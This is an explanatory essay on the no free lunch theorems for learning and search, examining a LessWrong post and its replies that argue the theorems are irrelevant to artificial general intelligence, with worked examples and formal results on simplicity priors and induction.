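# The LessWrong argument that the no free lunch theorems are irrelevant to artificial general intelligence

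## What the no free lunch theorems prove

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results from the 1990s, due chiefly to David Wolpert and William Macready. They prove that all algorithms for learning from data, or for searching among options, do equally well on average over every possible problem of a given kind, when each problem counts the same. Some people cite them as proof that there can be no artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do or learn roughly as wide a range of tasks as people can. In *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a post from about 2022 on the discussion site LessWrong, the user Catnee calls this a very bad argument and holds that the theorems have no bearing on AGI.

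Judging the dispute takes some mathematics, though not much, since the proof of the main theorem is a matter of counting.

### The theorem for learning

The earliest no free lunch theorems concern supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives example inputs with their correct outputs and must predict the outputs for other inputs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of reading handwriting, where the inputs are all images of a certain size and the outputs are letters and numerals.

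Suppose there are finite numbers n of possible inputs and k of possible outputs. The target function is the unknown rule that assigns the correct output to each input. Any of the k outputs can go with any of the n inputs, so there are k^n possible target functions. The algorithm gets the target's values on m of the inputs, which are its training data, and has to predict the values on the other n − m. Any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions counts as a learning algorithm here, even one that always answers 0. The measure of failure is off-training-set error, the fraction of those n − m inputs on which the prediction is wrong.

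Lattimore and Hutter show that averaging that error over all k^n targets, with equal weight for each, gives (k − 1)/k for every algorithm, whatever the training inputs were. Blind guessing has the same error rate, which is one half with two possible outputs and nine tenths with ten.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the counting argument. The m observations fix m values of the target and leave n − m open. Each open value can be any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) targets fit the data. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) targets, whichever output is chosen, so the targets that fit the data split evenly over the k possible outputs at that input. All of these targets produce the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same prediction for all of them and is right for exactly one in k. This holds at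 every unseen input and for every set of training data, so it also holds for the average.

Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would then guess that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, and exactly as many send 0 to 9. One of the latter gives the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19.

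Statisticians would call the equal weights a uniform prior. A prior weights each possible target function by how likely one thinks it is before seeing any data, and a uniform prior treats them all as equally likely. Choosing a target under this prior is like rolling a fair k-sided die once for each input to set its output. Past rolls don't help predict the next one, so the outputs already seen don't help predict the rest. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf write in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) that learning is impossible in such a scenario.

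### Two learners and eight functions

A small example has three inputs, a, b and c, and two outputs, 0 and 1, which makes eight possible target functions. A learner is given the target's values at a and b and has to predict its value at c. Learner M predicts the shared value if the two values match, and 0 otherwise. Learner R always predicts the opposite of M.

| Target's values at a, b, c | M's prediction for c | M | R |
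|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right on four of the eight targets. M is right on both constant functions, the first and last rows, and R is right on neither. On the other six targets, M is right on two and R on four. M's failures on 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, which look constant until the last input, offset its success on the constant functions. On the four targets where a and b differ, M is right half the time, as a guesser would be.

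M and R draw opposite conclusions from the same data. An algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some predictions over others that fit the data equally well, and both M and R have one. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021), the valid lesson of the theorems is that a procedure that works from data alone must have some inductive bias, and that no such procedure succeeds in every situation.

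Rules that guess yes or no all have the same spread of errors across the possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and who finds out after each guess. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Giving probabilities instead of a yes or no can reduce the difference in error between good and bad histories, but the average error stays at one half.

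Wolpert often illustrates the theorems by comparing cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a routine way to choose between learning algorithms, tests each one on data held back from its training and picks the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation would pick the one that does worst. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert proved that, loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation has the lower off-training-set error on as many targets as cross-validation does. In the chapter *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that this is exact only if each win is weighted by its size, and concedes that it is difficult to produce targets on which anti-cross-validation wins.

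The result depends on the loss function, the rule for scoring mistakes. It holds when every guess has the same total loss, summed over all possible true outputs. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) calls such loss functions "homogeneous". Counting errors meets this condition, but squared error does not, because a guess near the middle of the range can never be very far off.

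### From Hume to search

The worry behind the theorems predates machine learning. In 1739–1740 the philosopher David Hume argued that even if things have always occurred together in our experience, we have no reason to infer anything about things we have not experienced. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists Tom Mitchell, in 1980, among the first to show with some rigour that learning without any bias is futile. Satosi Watanabe had discussed a result of this type as early as 1969. Wolpert had an early version of the theorems by 1992. Schaffer's *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal degree of bad performance in others. Wolpert's full treatment followed in 1996. He credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name "no free lunch".

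Schaffer's law drew objections almost at once. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a 1995 reply, grants that the law is true but argues that it matters only in a uniformly random universe. Catnee makes much the same objection on LessWrong.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extended the result from learning to search. A search problem is a cost function, which assigns a cost to each of a finite number of options, and the searcher wants an option with a low cost, such as a short route through a list of cities. The search method tests one option at a time and chooses the next based on the options and costs so far. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct options, so retesting an option neither helps nor hurts a method. Averaged over all possible cost functions, every method has the same chance of finding any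 given list of costs after a given number of tests. Any score computed from that list, such as the lowest cost so far, therefore has the same average for every method. As in the learning theorem, this is because, with equal weights on all cost functions, the costs already found give no information about untested options.

Hill descending, which keeps moving to the lowest-cost neighbouring option, therefore finds low costs no faster on average than hill climbing, which moves to the highest-cost one. Random search does as well as either. However, the theorem does not account for computing time, so a method that takes a second per test and one that takes a week count as equals. It also does not cover techniques such as branch and bound, which rely on the costs of partial solutions as well as complete ones.

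The search paper became the better known of the two. Wolpert reports that it had over 10,000 Google Scholar citations by the summer of 2020.

### What the averages leave open

A statement about an average over all problems implies very little about any smaller set of problems. The counting argument shows only that no algorithm can be right about two targets that agree on the training data and disagree at the unseen input, like 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1. For any set of targets that contains no such pair, some algorithm gets every member right, as Learner M does on the constant functions.

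In the 19-number case, an algorithm could always fit a straight line, using the same arithmetic of remainders. There are 361 such lines, and two observations are enough to tell any one of them from the rest. After two observations, the algorithm therefore predicts all 361 without error, while a guesser would be wrong 18 times out of 19. By the theorem, the algorithm must do worse than guessing, on average, across all the other functions. But there are about 2 septillion functions in all (a 2 with 24 zeros), so its error rate on the others is higher than the guesser's by an average of less than one part in a billion trillion.

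This arithmetic makes one corollary somewhat less troubling. Strauss and Balasubramanian call it maddening in *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to the 1997 paper: if a new search method beats its rivals on a set of benchmark problems, it must do worse than they do on average over all the problems outside the set. The corollary is correct, but how troubling it is depends on how much worse the method does and whether anyone will ever meet those problems. An average over all problems doesn't determine either.

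Wolpert and Macready noticed that two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in how widely they beat each other. One may win by a wide margin on a few problems, while the other wins on more problems but only ever narrowly. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding large losses would then have a reason to prefer the first, even with every problem weighted equally.

The learning theorem also covers only error on unseen inputs, whereas most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, including those in the training data. The equality between learners fails under that usual measure. In the three-input example, a learner that reproduces the values at a and b correctly is certain to get two of the three inputs right and averages five sixths overall, whatever it predicts for c. A learner that gets either of those values wrong averages less. Wolpert's reason for excluding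 the training inputs is that success on them shows memory rather than generalisation, though he regards off-training-set error as an analytic tool, not as the right or wrong way to measure performance. The choice of measure matters a good deal when there are few possible inputs and they keep recurring, but much less for inputs such as photographs, which are almost always new.

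## The LessWrong post and the replies to it

*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* is a few paragraphs long. Catnee first objects that the theorem, which some people cite against AGI, is about predicting random, uniformly distributed data. Catnee says anyone could learn this from Wikipedia, and thinks people cite mathematical results that sound relevant without understanding what they originally meant or where they stop applying.

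This is a fair summary of the theorem, but Catnee does not argue in the post that real data are different, leaving that to a linked page. Most of the post is an argument about resources.

### Budgets and bundles

According to Catnee, the sceptics reason that the theorem makes it impossible to create an algorithm that does many tasks. To apply this claim to real systems, one would have to add a limit on some physical quantity, such as disk space, training time, money or even the weight of the equipment. Catnee grants that, with such a limit, one could probably take any single problem that a general algorithm solves and use the same resources to build an algorithm that does better on it. As Catnee says, this is no longer the original theorem. It also doesn't specify how much better the specialised algorithm would be, so even the tiniest improvement would satisfy it.

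If the generalist looks mediocre compared with the specialists, Catnee suggests raising the budget and combining all the specialists into one big system. A sceptic could use the larger budget to build even better specialists, but Catnee expects diminishing returns because many tasks have a maximum possible performance. For example, no system can improve on always getting arithmetic right or predicting a protein's exact structure. Catnee also mentions distilling (training one model to reproduce what others do) and amplifying (using more computation to improve on a model's own answers). Catnee concludes that, with enough of all this, a general-purpose algorithm can be "as good as we like in any task".

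The resource argument counters only the looser belief that a system good at many things must be poor at each of them. It doesn't refute the theorems, which hold however much computation an algorithm uses. A bigger computer can't extract information that the data don't contain. A sceptic who relied on the theorems could therefore accept everything Catnee says about resources and still object.

It does fairly well against that belief, but a system can have other advantages even when its accuracy can't improve. A pocket calculator and a large general model may both get a sum right, but the calculator will use far less energy. In some activities, success also depends on how well rivals do. A trading firm that reacts slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit, so even a small advantage may matter a great deal.

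### The low-entropy universe

The claim that the real world is different comes from the page that Catnee links, Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on mathematics and AI. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, credits the page to LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky uses "no free lunch" broadly, to cover many theorems showing that some problem has no general solution. The idea they share, as he puts it, is that for every universe in which an action gains you $5, there is another in which the same action loses you $5. He replies that this holds across universes whose atoms are arranged at random, but that ours has low entropy, which here means it is much more ordered and predictable than a random arrangement.

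Two of his examples come from computer science. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is, with some qualifications, NP-hard, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet proteins in living things fold reliably. Yudkowsky argues that some possible proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape, and that living things rely on proteins that fold the same way each time. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt, but programmers can choose programs that do halt, or consider only computations that finish within a quadrillion steps.

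These examples are looser parallels to Wolpert's theorems than they seem. Both examples concern the worst case, which often doesn't matter if the hard cases can be avoided. Wolpert's theorems concern an average over all cases. To argue that they don't apply, one must claim that the problems people and machines meet, taken as a whole, differ from a uniform draw over all possible functions in a way an algorithm can exploit. The remark about low entropy is such a claim, though only in outline.

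Yudkowsky concedes that some no free lunch theorems, broadly defined, do apply to our universe. He counts the second law of thermodynamics as one, and it rules out perpetual motion machines, at least on standard physics, because its assumptions appear to hold here. Calling a result a no free lunch theorem therefore doesn't establish whether it applies, and one has to check what the particular theorem assumes.

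Arbital's other argument, which doesn't depend on physics, is that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can forbid an intelligence from working at least that well. Any argument that a no free lunch theorem rules out machine intelligence in general must "Prove Too Much", meaning that it would also rule out human intelligence. The brain is a physical system too, and the theorems don't distinguish between neurons and chips.

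This is a good reply to someone who thinks the theorems rule out machines that match people. However, it only establishes human ability as a minimum, and leaves open how far beyond that a machine could go. It also has little force against a sceptic who says that human intelligence isn't general either, because that sceptic can accept that brains work and still hold that any machine will be a specialist of some sort, as people are. The dispute is then about how much such a specialist can do, which the theorems don't settle.

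### The comment thread

The replies on LessWrong mostly accept Catnee's conclusion but argue about the reasons for it. One commenter compares an algorithm specialised to chess with one that plays games in general. With the same amount of computing, the chess program can have a large advantage because it contains precomputed data, such as a table of good opening moves. But somebody had to do that precomputation, possibly human players in their heads. A general algorithm could therefore learn the rules of chess, do a large amount of precomputation itself, and then play just as well with the same resources. The commenter adds that no algorithm can hold precomputed values for all possible games, because there are too many.

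A reply asks how this contradicts anything in the post. Once the physical limits loosen, a system can accumulate precomputation along with memory and money, and another reply calls precomputation just another resource. That is true, but these replies overlook a distinction in the chess comment. If a system only stores good openings for a thousand games, they don't help it play a new one, whereas a system that works out good openings from the rules can play the new game after some preparation. Catnee's bundle of specialists is the first kind of system, while most definitions of AGI require the second.

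After reading Wolpert's 1997 paper on search, another commenter suspects that Wolpert helped to cause the misunderstanding of his theorem's implications because "he does not understand them himself". The commenter objects that Wolpert never justifies the assumption behind the theorem, and says that one can use induction in the real world, as Wolpert presumably does himself.

Wolpert surely does rely on induction, as Hume did. But Hume asked what justifies induction, and pointing out that everyone relies on it doesn't answer him. The charge also overlooks Wolpert's emphasis that the theorems don't only concern a uniform prior. Loosely speaking, for any two induction algorithms, as many priors favour the first as favour the second. One may doubt that counting priors tells us much about our world, and so question the result's relevance, but this doesn't show that Wolpert has misread his own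 theorem.

A milder comment calls the theorem tangentially relevant because it may help show what people mean by "intelligence". This is plausible, since the best AI system performs the same as a random guesser on unseen inputs when every target is weighted equally. Anyone who ranks systems by intelligence must therefore be weighting some problems more than others.

One commenter draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same fact, arguing that with a reasonable prior, intelligence is well defined and some things are smarter than others, as the language model GPT-3 is smarter than its predecessor GPT-2. The commenter recommends the paper on universal intelligence, a measure from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores a system across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The commenter also sees no need to appeal to the real world, arguing that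 one can make sense of any environment that isn't maximally random by applying Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. This claim goes well beyond Yudkowsky's, which relies on a fact about our universe in particular, and the commenter gives no proof of it.

### Where bundling runs out

Bundling specialist programs plainly works for a fixed list of tasks, and no theorem rules it out. For a thousand tasks, one could build the best specialist that resources allow for each, then add a switch that reads the task's name and starts the right program. The bundle would need about a thousand times the storage of one specialist, but it would run only one at a time, so each answer would take little more computation than before.

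The problem arises when the list of tasks is open-ended. Suppose each task is to answer yes or no to every possible string of n bits. There are 2^n strings and two possible answers for each, which makes 2^(2^n) different tasks. With n = 10, a table of 1,024 bits can hold the correct answers for any one task, but there are 2^1024 tasks, or about 10^308. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the universe can register about 10^90 bits in its matter, or 10^120 if gravity is included. Even 10^120 bits could hold only about 10^117 such tables, so a bundle that used all of that capacity would cover less than one task in 10^190.

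Storage isn't the only difficulty, because the switch also has to select the right specialist. If someone gives the system the full table for a new task, it can look up the answers, but that person has already solved the task. If the system gets only examples, it has to infer the task from them. Suppose it has seen the right answers for 1,000 of the 1,024 strings. About 16.8 million tasks (2^24) still fit, and by the counting argument, the right answer for each unseen string is yes in half of them and no in the other half. Choosing the specialist with the best record so far doesn't help, because that is cross-validation, which Wolpert's theorem also covers.

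A bundle can therefore handle a new task only if the task resembles the old ones in some way that the examples reveal. The resource argument depends on this assumption about the structure of the world. Since AGI has to learn new tasks as people do, the claim that Catnee leaves to the linked page matters more to the argument than the one that takes up most of the post.

An algorithm can be much shorter than a bundle if it makes such an assumption. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that, for any length n, a single predictor can succeed on every sequence that some program of n bits or fewer generates. It runs all programs up to that length in parallel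 and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far, so it doesn't need to store a specialist for each sequence. The predictor need be only slightly longer than n bits, and Legg proves that no predictor that succeeds on all these sequences can be much shorter.

The predictor needs less storage but more computation. With n = 400, which is only 50 bytes, it has up to 2^401 programs to run. Lloyd puts the number of elementary operations in the history of the universe at no more than 10^120, fewer than one per program. The predictor must also have built into it the number of those programs that go on producing output forever, and no algorithm can compute that number for every n.

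### "As good as we like in any task"

Legg also proves that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. The proof constructs the sequence by repeatedly taking the predictor's next guess and writing down the opposite. If a predictor starts with 0 and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will recur, this method gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong even though the pattern is simple. Adding a specialist in alternating sequences would fix this case, but the enlarged system is also a computable predictor, so the same method produces a new sequence that defeats it. For each such sequence, some other program hardly longer than the predictor gets every symbol right. The phrase "any task" is therefore wrong if taken literally, even for a system with unlimited time and memory.

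No program can perform an undecidable task perfectly. To judge whether programs halt, for example, a system can run each one for a long time and answer that those still running never will. A long enough run gets every answer right on any finite list of programs, but no algorithm can work out in general how long is enough. The system could therefore come as close to the maximum as Catnee likes, but nobody could tell how close it was.

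Unpredictable tasks are a weaker objection to the claim, because Catnee later explains it as coming as close as we need to "maximum performance". For a fair coin, the maximum is being right half the time, and any guess achieves that. For natural processes, people may not know what the maximum is. Meteorologists trace a two-week limit on weather prediction to Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports predictability for more than twice that long.

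These exceptions don't count against AGI, because people also can't reliably predict coin tosses or determine, for every program, whether it halts. But they do show that Catnee's claim is stronger than the argument requires.

How much extra resources can achieve also depends on time. *What are the "no free lunch" theorems?*, an explainer from the introductory website AISafety.info, quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple as saying that solving problems under worst-case assumptions is "so easy it's trivial", because no method does better than brute-force search. The explainer also notes that Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over every computable explanation, takes five lines of pseudocode. At the other extreme, a program for tic-tac-toe is trivial too, and the hard and important problems lie between these extremes.

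This is a problem for an argument that removes the limit on computation. Trying every combination of just 400 yes-or-no choices would take more than Lloyd's 10^120 operations. If resources were unlimited, brute force would be enough and there would be little need for intelligence. A system with any realistic limit has to find good options without trying them all, which it can do only if its problems have some structure to exploit.

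### A common view on the forum

Catnee's post drew little attention. It dates from 4 October 2022 and has 18 points, a score based on readers' votes, and 7 comments, according to a list of posts beneath Erik Jenner's *How are you dealing with ontology identification?* (2022), an unrelated LessWrong post. A post about evolution from an hour later has 50 points and 46 comments. The view was also not new on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had already written the page that Catnee links, and Byrnes had drafted a similar explanation a few months before.

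The same answer has since become standard introductory material. AISafety.info posted its explainer to LessWrong in February 2025, without the argument about budgets. The explainer accepts that no system can perform well in every possible universe, but replies that AGI has to perform well in only one, whose laws provide a lot of structure. An algorithm can "pay for lunch" by doing badly in universes that nobody lives in. A version for the website adds that the sceptics' argument would also make human intelligence impossible. But if the sceptics mean only that nothing can be fully general, their argument implies only that people aren't fully general, which many sceptics would happily accept. The explainer also predicts that artificial systems will exploit the universe's structure much more effectively than people have, which the theorems neither rule out nor give any reason to expect.

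## Whether the structure of the world answers the theorems

People who dismiss the theorems usually argue that the world isn't uniformly random, so an average over equally weighted problems doesn't apply to it. One commenter on *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* goes further and claims that any structure is sufficient, as long as one uses Occam's razor. The small example with three inputs and eight target functions is enough to check both claims.

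### Structure helps a learner whose bias fits it

In that example, Learner M predicts that c has the value that a and b share, or 0 if they differ, and Learner R predicts the opposite. Suppose each of the two constant functions has probability w, and the other six share the remaining 1 − 2w equally. M is right on both constant functions and on two of the other six, so its accuracy is 2w + (1 − 2w)/3 = 1/3 + 4w/3.

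| Probabilities of the targets | M's accuracy | R's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All eight equally likely (w = 1/8) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Constant functions more likely (w = 1/4) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Constant functions impossible (w = 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only targets with an even number of 1s, equally likely | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Only the first row is uniformly random, yet M beats guessing in just one of the other three. M does worst in the last row, even though it has the strictest pattern, with the values at a and b determining the value at c.

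A strict pattern can even be useless to every learner. Suppose the number of 1s is always even, but the learner sees only the value at a. Two possible targets remain, and they disagree at both b and c, so no learner can do better than guessing at either point. Lattimore and Hutter mention that every algorithm still has the same average loss under some non-uniform priors.

Answering the theorems requires some claim about which problems are likely, and the learner's bias has to fit those problems. The claim that any structure is enough is therefore too strong.

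### Wolpert's theorem about priors

Wolpert would agree with this. His 2020 chapter writes an algorithm's expected performance as a sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability multiplied by how well the algorithm does on it. The algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems. He had already written in 1996, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, that some algorithms tend to do better than others in the real world because the distribution is not uniform. But he denies that non-uniformity alone gives anyone a reason to choose a particular algorithm.

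He supports this with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of targets. Each target has the same average weight across all possible priors, so averaging over priors gives the same result as using the uniform prior, and all algorithms tie again. This is the sense in which "as many priors" favour one algorithm as favour another.

But counting priors also requires a choice of weights. As w runs from 0 to 1/2 in the example, M beats guessing across three quarters of the range. M and R tie only if all ways of distributing probability over the eight functions get equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that moving from functions to priors settles nothing, because the original worry about equal weights applies there too.

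Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that Wolpert took a stronger position in 1996 than in 1992. In 1992 he argued only that nobody can rule out a completely random universe in advance. In 1996 he argued that the uniform prior had a preferred status as the average case, and that anyone using a particular algorithm had to show that the true prior favoured that algorithm. They reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform prior first, and they doubt that it even makes sense to speak of an objective probability distribution over learning situations. By 2021, Wolpert was writing that the theorems don't assume that a uniform prior governs the universe or best expresses our ignorance. He now called them a tool for analysing how algorithms relate to each other.

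The 2021 position gives little support to scepticism about AGI, because if the theorems assign no probability to any kind of world, they can't show that a machine is likely to fail in this one.

### Schurz's objection and a real free lunch

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz objects that the uniform prior is far from neutral. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, if every sequence of 0s and 1s of a given length is equally likely, then an endless sequence has probability 1 of being one that no program can generate. In Schurz's words, people who adopt this prior are "a priori certain that the world is irregular", which means they have assumed that induction will fail.

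Schurz prefers a prior that is uniform over frequencies. With three inputs, this gives probability 1/4 each to functions with zero, one, two and three 1s. Each constant function then has probability 1/4 and each of the others 1/12. The second row of the table uses this prior, and M is right two thirds of the time.

Wolpert answers that physics contradicts this prior. Statistical mechanics treats all the detailed arrangements of a system, rather than all the frequencies, as equally likely, and thousands of experiments support it. This is a good objection to Schurz's prior as a general rule, but it is much weaker as evidence about learning problems, because nobody tries to predict the arrangement of molecules in a gas in detail. Physicists predict totals, and the uniform prior over arrangements is very informative about those. In a million fair coin tosses, the share of heads will almost certainly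 lie between 49.7% and 50.3%, even though each toss is unpredictable.

Schurz also defends induction without a prior over worlds. In this defence, a forecaster follows many methods and gives more weight to those with better records. Suppose 1,024 methods each state a probability for the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The penalty for each symbol is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the method gave to the symbol that occurred, so a method that always says 50% is penalised one bit per symbol. The forecaster starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule. The combined forecast gives any whole sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best method gave it. Its total penalty is therefore at most 10 bits more than the best method's, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

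Wolpert accepts guarantees of this kind as free lunches. His theorems equate two algorithms' separate average performances, but one algorithm may still never lose badly to the other. However, the guarantee only limits how far the combination can fall behind the methods in the pool. If all 1,024 methods do no better than a coin flip, neither does the combination. Wolpert therefore denies that Schurz has solved Hume's problem.

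Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more modest conclusion from the theorems, that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another learner succeeds. This conclusion doesn't depend on equal weights. They add that many standard algorithms also use a model supplied by the user, meaning a limited set of hypotheses suited to the problem, and theory can show that the algorithm does about as well as that model allows. This explains why cross-validation is more sensible than its opposite. This reasoning helps less with AGI, because a system that has to choose its own models for new problems is, as a whole, one that again learns from data alone. Its designers need an assumption that covers a very wide range of problems.

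### Simplicity as the assumption

The leading candidate for a structure that answers the theorems is that real problems have short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Lattimore and Hutter contrast a million 1s, which take a few words to describe, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits.

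Very few strings can be shortened much. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 1 in 2^k strings can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. A target function with yes-or-no answers is also a string, with one bit for each input, so a uniform draw almost always produces a target with no pattern to find.

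Solomonoff's prior reverses this emphasis. It weights a string by the probability that a computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses determine the program. A program of ℓ bits that produces such output contributes 2^−ℓ to the weight, so a program 10 bits shorter contributes 1,024 times as much.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this prior allows a free lunch. Their learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. If those labels are all 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. A very short program prints 1s for ever, so the all-1s function keeps a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, while the share of every other function that fits the same data shrinks towards zero. On all other training data, the learner can do at least as well as guessing. Its average error is therefore below one half, though perhaps only slightly, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result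 "extremely weak".

A stronger result holds for a learner that picks the simplest target that fits the data. If a small fraction θ of the n possible inputs is in the training data and the target has a complexity of K bits, the error on the unseen inputs is at most about 2K/(nθ). With ten million inputs, a tenth of them for training and a target of 10,000 bits, that is about 2%. For a patternless target, K is about as large as n, so the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

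The guarantee also requires broad training data. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with 16 inputs, the four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first bit. If the training data are the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest target that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training inputs at random makes this failure unlikely. No program can find the simplest fit in every case, so a real system can only approximate this learner.

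These results support a weaker version of the LessWrong comment. Occam's razor works if the target is much simpler than a random one, the data are broad enough and the learner can find the simple explanation. These conditions are much stricter than "not maximally random".

### Do real problems and real networks share this bias?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that the structure of the world does answer the theorems. In their view, highly complex data are extremely uncommon in practice, and the biases of neural networks suit the structure that real problems share. They reported that networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields, and that language models gave higher probability to low-complexity sequences even before training, when their weights were random. They took this to justify the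 trend towards using a few kinds of model for everything.

That trend has continued, which is good evidence that one broad bias works for many problems. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the finding, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why the bias should keep working.

They illustrate the first question with their example of functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Adding x³ − 4x² to each of the 361 straight lines gives another set of 361 functions, including the odd cubic that fits the same three observations as the line. A learner that chooses from one set does well on targets in that set and badly on most targets in the other. The sets are the same size, so size gives no reason to prefer the lines, even though they look like a natural choice. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar problem because it depends on the programming language. For strings of any given length,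 one can design a language in which almost any chosen strings are simple.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to the natural answer to the second question, which is that simplicity has worked so far. They treat each past problem as a single input and its complete solution as the output. If all possible lists of solutions are equally likely, the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

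Evolution can strengthen an existing bias but can't create one from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that give the right answer survive. If the first generation contains every function in equal proportion, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive three days will survive the fourth, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the starting mix in nature was not uniform, because randomly rearranging molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

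They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by how many bits it takes to specify a prediction method, given everything the learner can already consult. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access needs only a short command to fetch it. Their ideal learner is a form of Solomonoff induction that averages over all programs with access to those sources. They prove that another predictor can beat this learner by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the predictor's code but not in the learner's sources, plus a small constant. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would easily beat the learner at predicting them, but nobody can write that program yet.

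This is the strongest formal reply to the idea that every kind of problem needs its own specialized method, since one general method predicts nearly as well as any predictor people could build. Like Schurz's, the guarantee is relative, so it doesn't show that the data are predictable at all. It also ignores computing time, and no program can carry out the ideal method. Ebtekar and colleagues think that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal method, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

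### Limiting the inputs instead of the targets

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, assume instead that some inputs occur much more often than others. They measure this with Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropy of order α is ln(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α), where Q(z) is the probability of item z and the sum is over all items. At α = 1, where this formula is undefined, its limit is the Shannon entropy. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of items, which is N for N equally likely items. If one of 11 items has probability 0.9 and the others have 0.01 each, the effective number is about 3.8 at α = 1/2.

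Suzuki and Wang prove that a version of the no free lunch theorem still holds when the effective number has an upper limit. If the limit is 2,000, then for any learner with at most 1,000 training examples and two possible labels, there is a case in which its average error is at least one quarter. In this case, 2,000 inputs are equally likely, at least half of them are missing from the training data, and some target makes the learner wrong on half of those. They also show that an amount of training data roughly proportional to the effective number is enough to bring a learner's training error close to its true error, whatever the size of the model. Replacing the labels with random ones drawn from ten options multiplies the effective number by ten, which fits the observation that networks generalise badly from scrambled labels.

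The assumption restricts which inputs appear but not which targets are likely. When the effective number of inputs is small, the same ones recur and a learner can succeed largely from memory, a kind of success that Wolpert's measure excludes. Suzuki and Wang also concede that estimating the entropy of a real data set would take at least as much data as learning from it, so their theory can't explain why a particular system works.

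### What no assumption removes

Even in a world of short programs, every deterministic, computable predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong. Legg's proof builds this sequence by making each term the opposite of the predictor's guess. A program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so assuming simplicity doesn't rule it out. Solomonoff induction is exempt only because no program can compute it.

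It is hard to see why the weather would compute the opposite of a forecaster's guesses, but an opponent with a copy of the forecaster's program could easily do so and would win every round of a guessing game. The forecaster can limit the losses by guessing at random, since an opponent who can't foresee the guesses wins only half the rounds on average.

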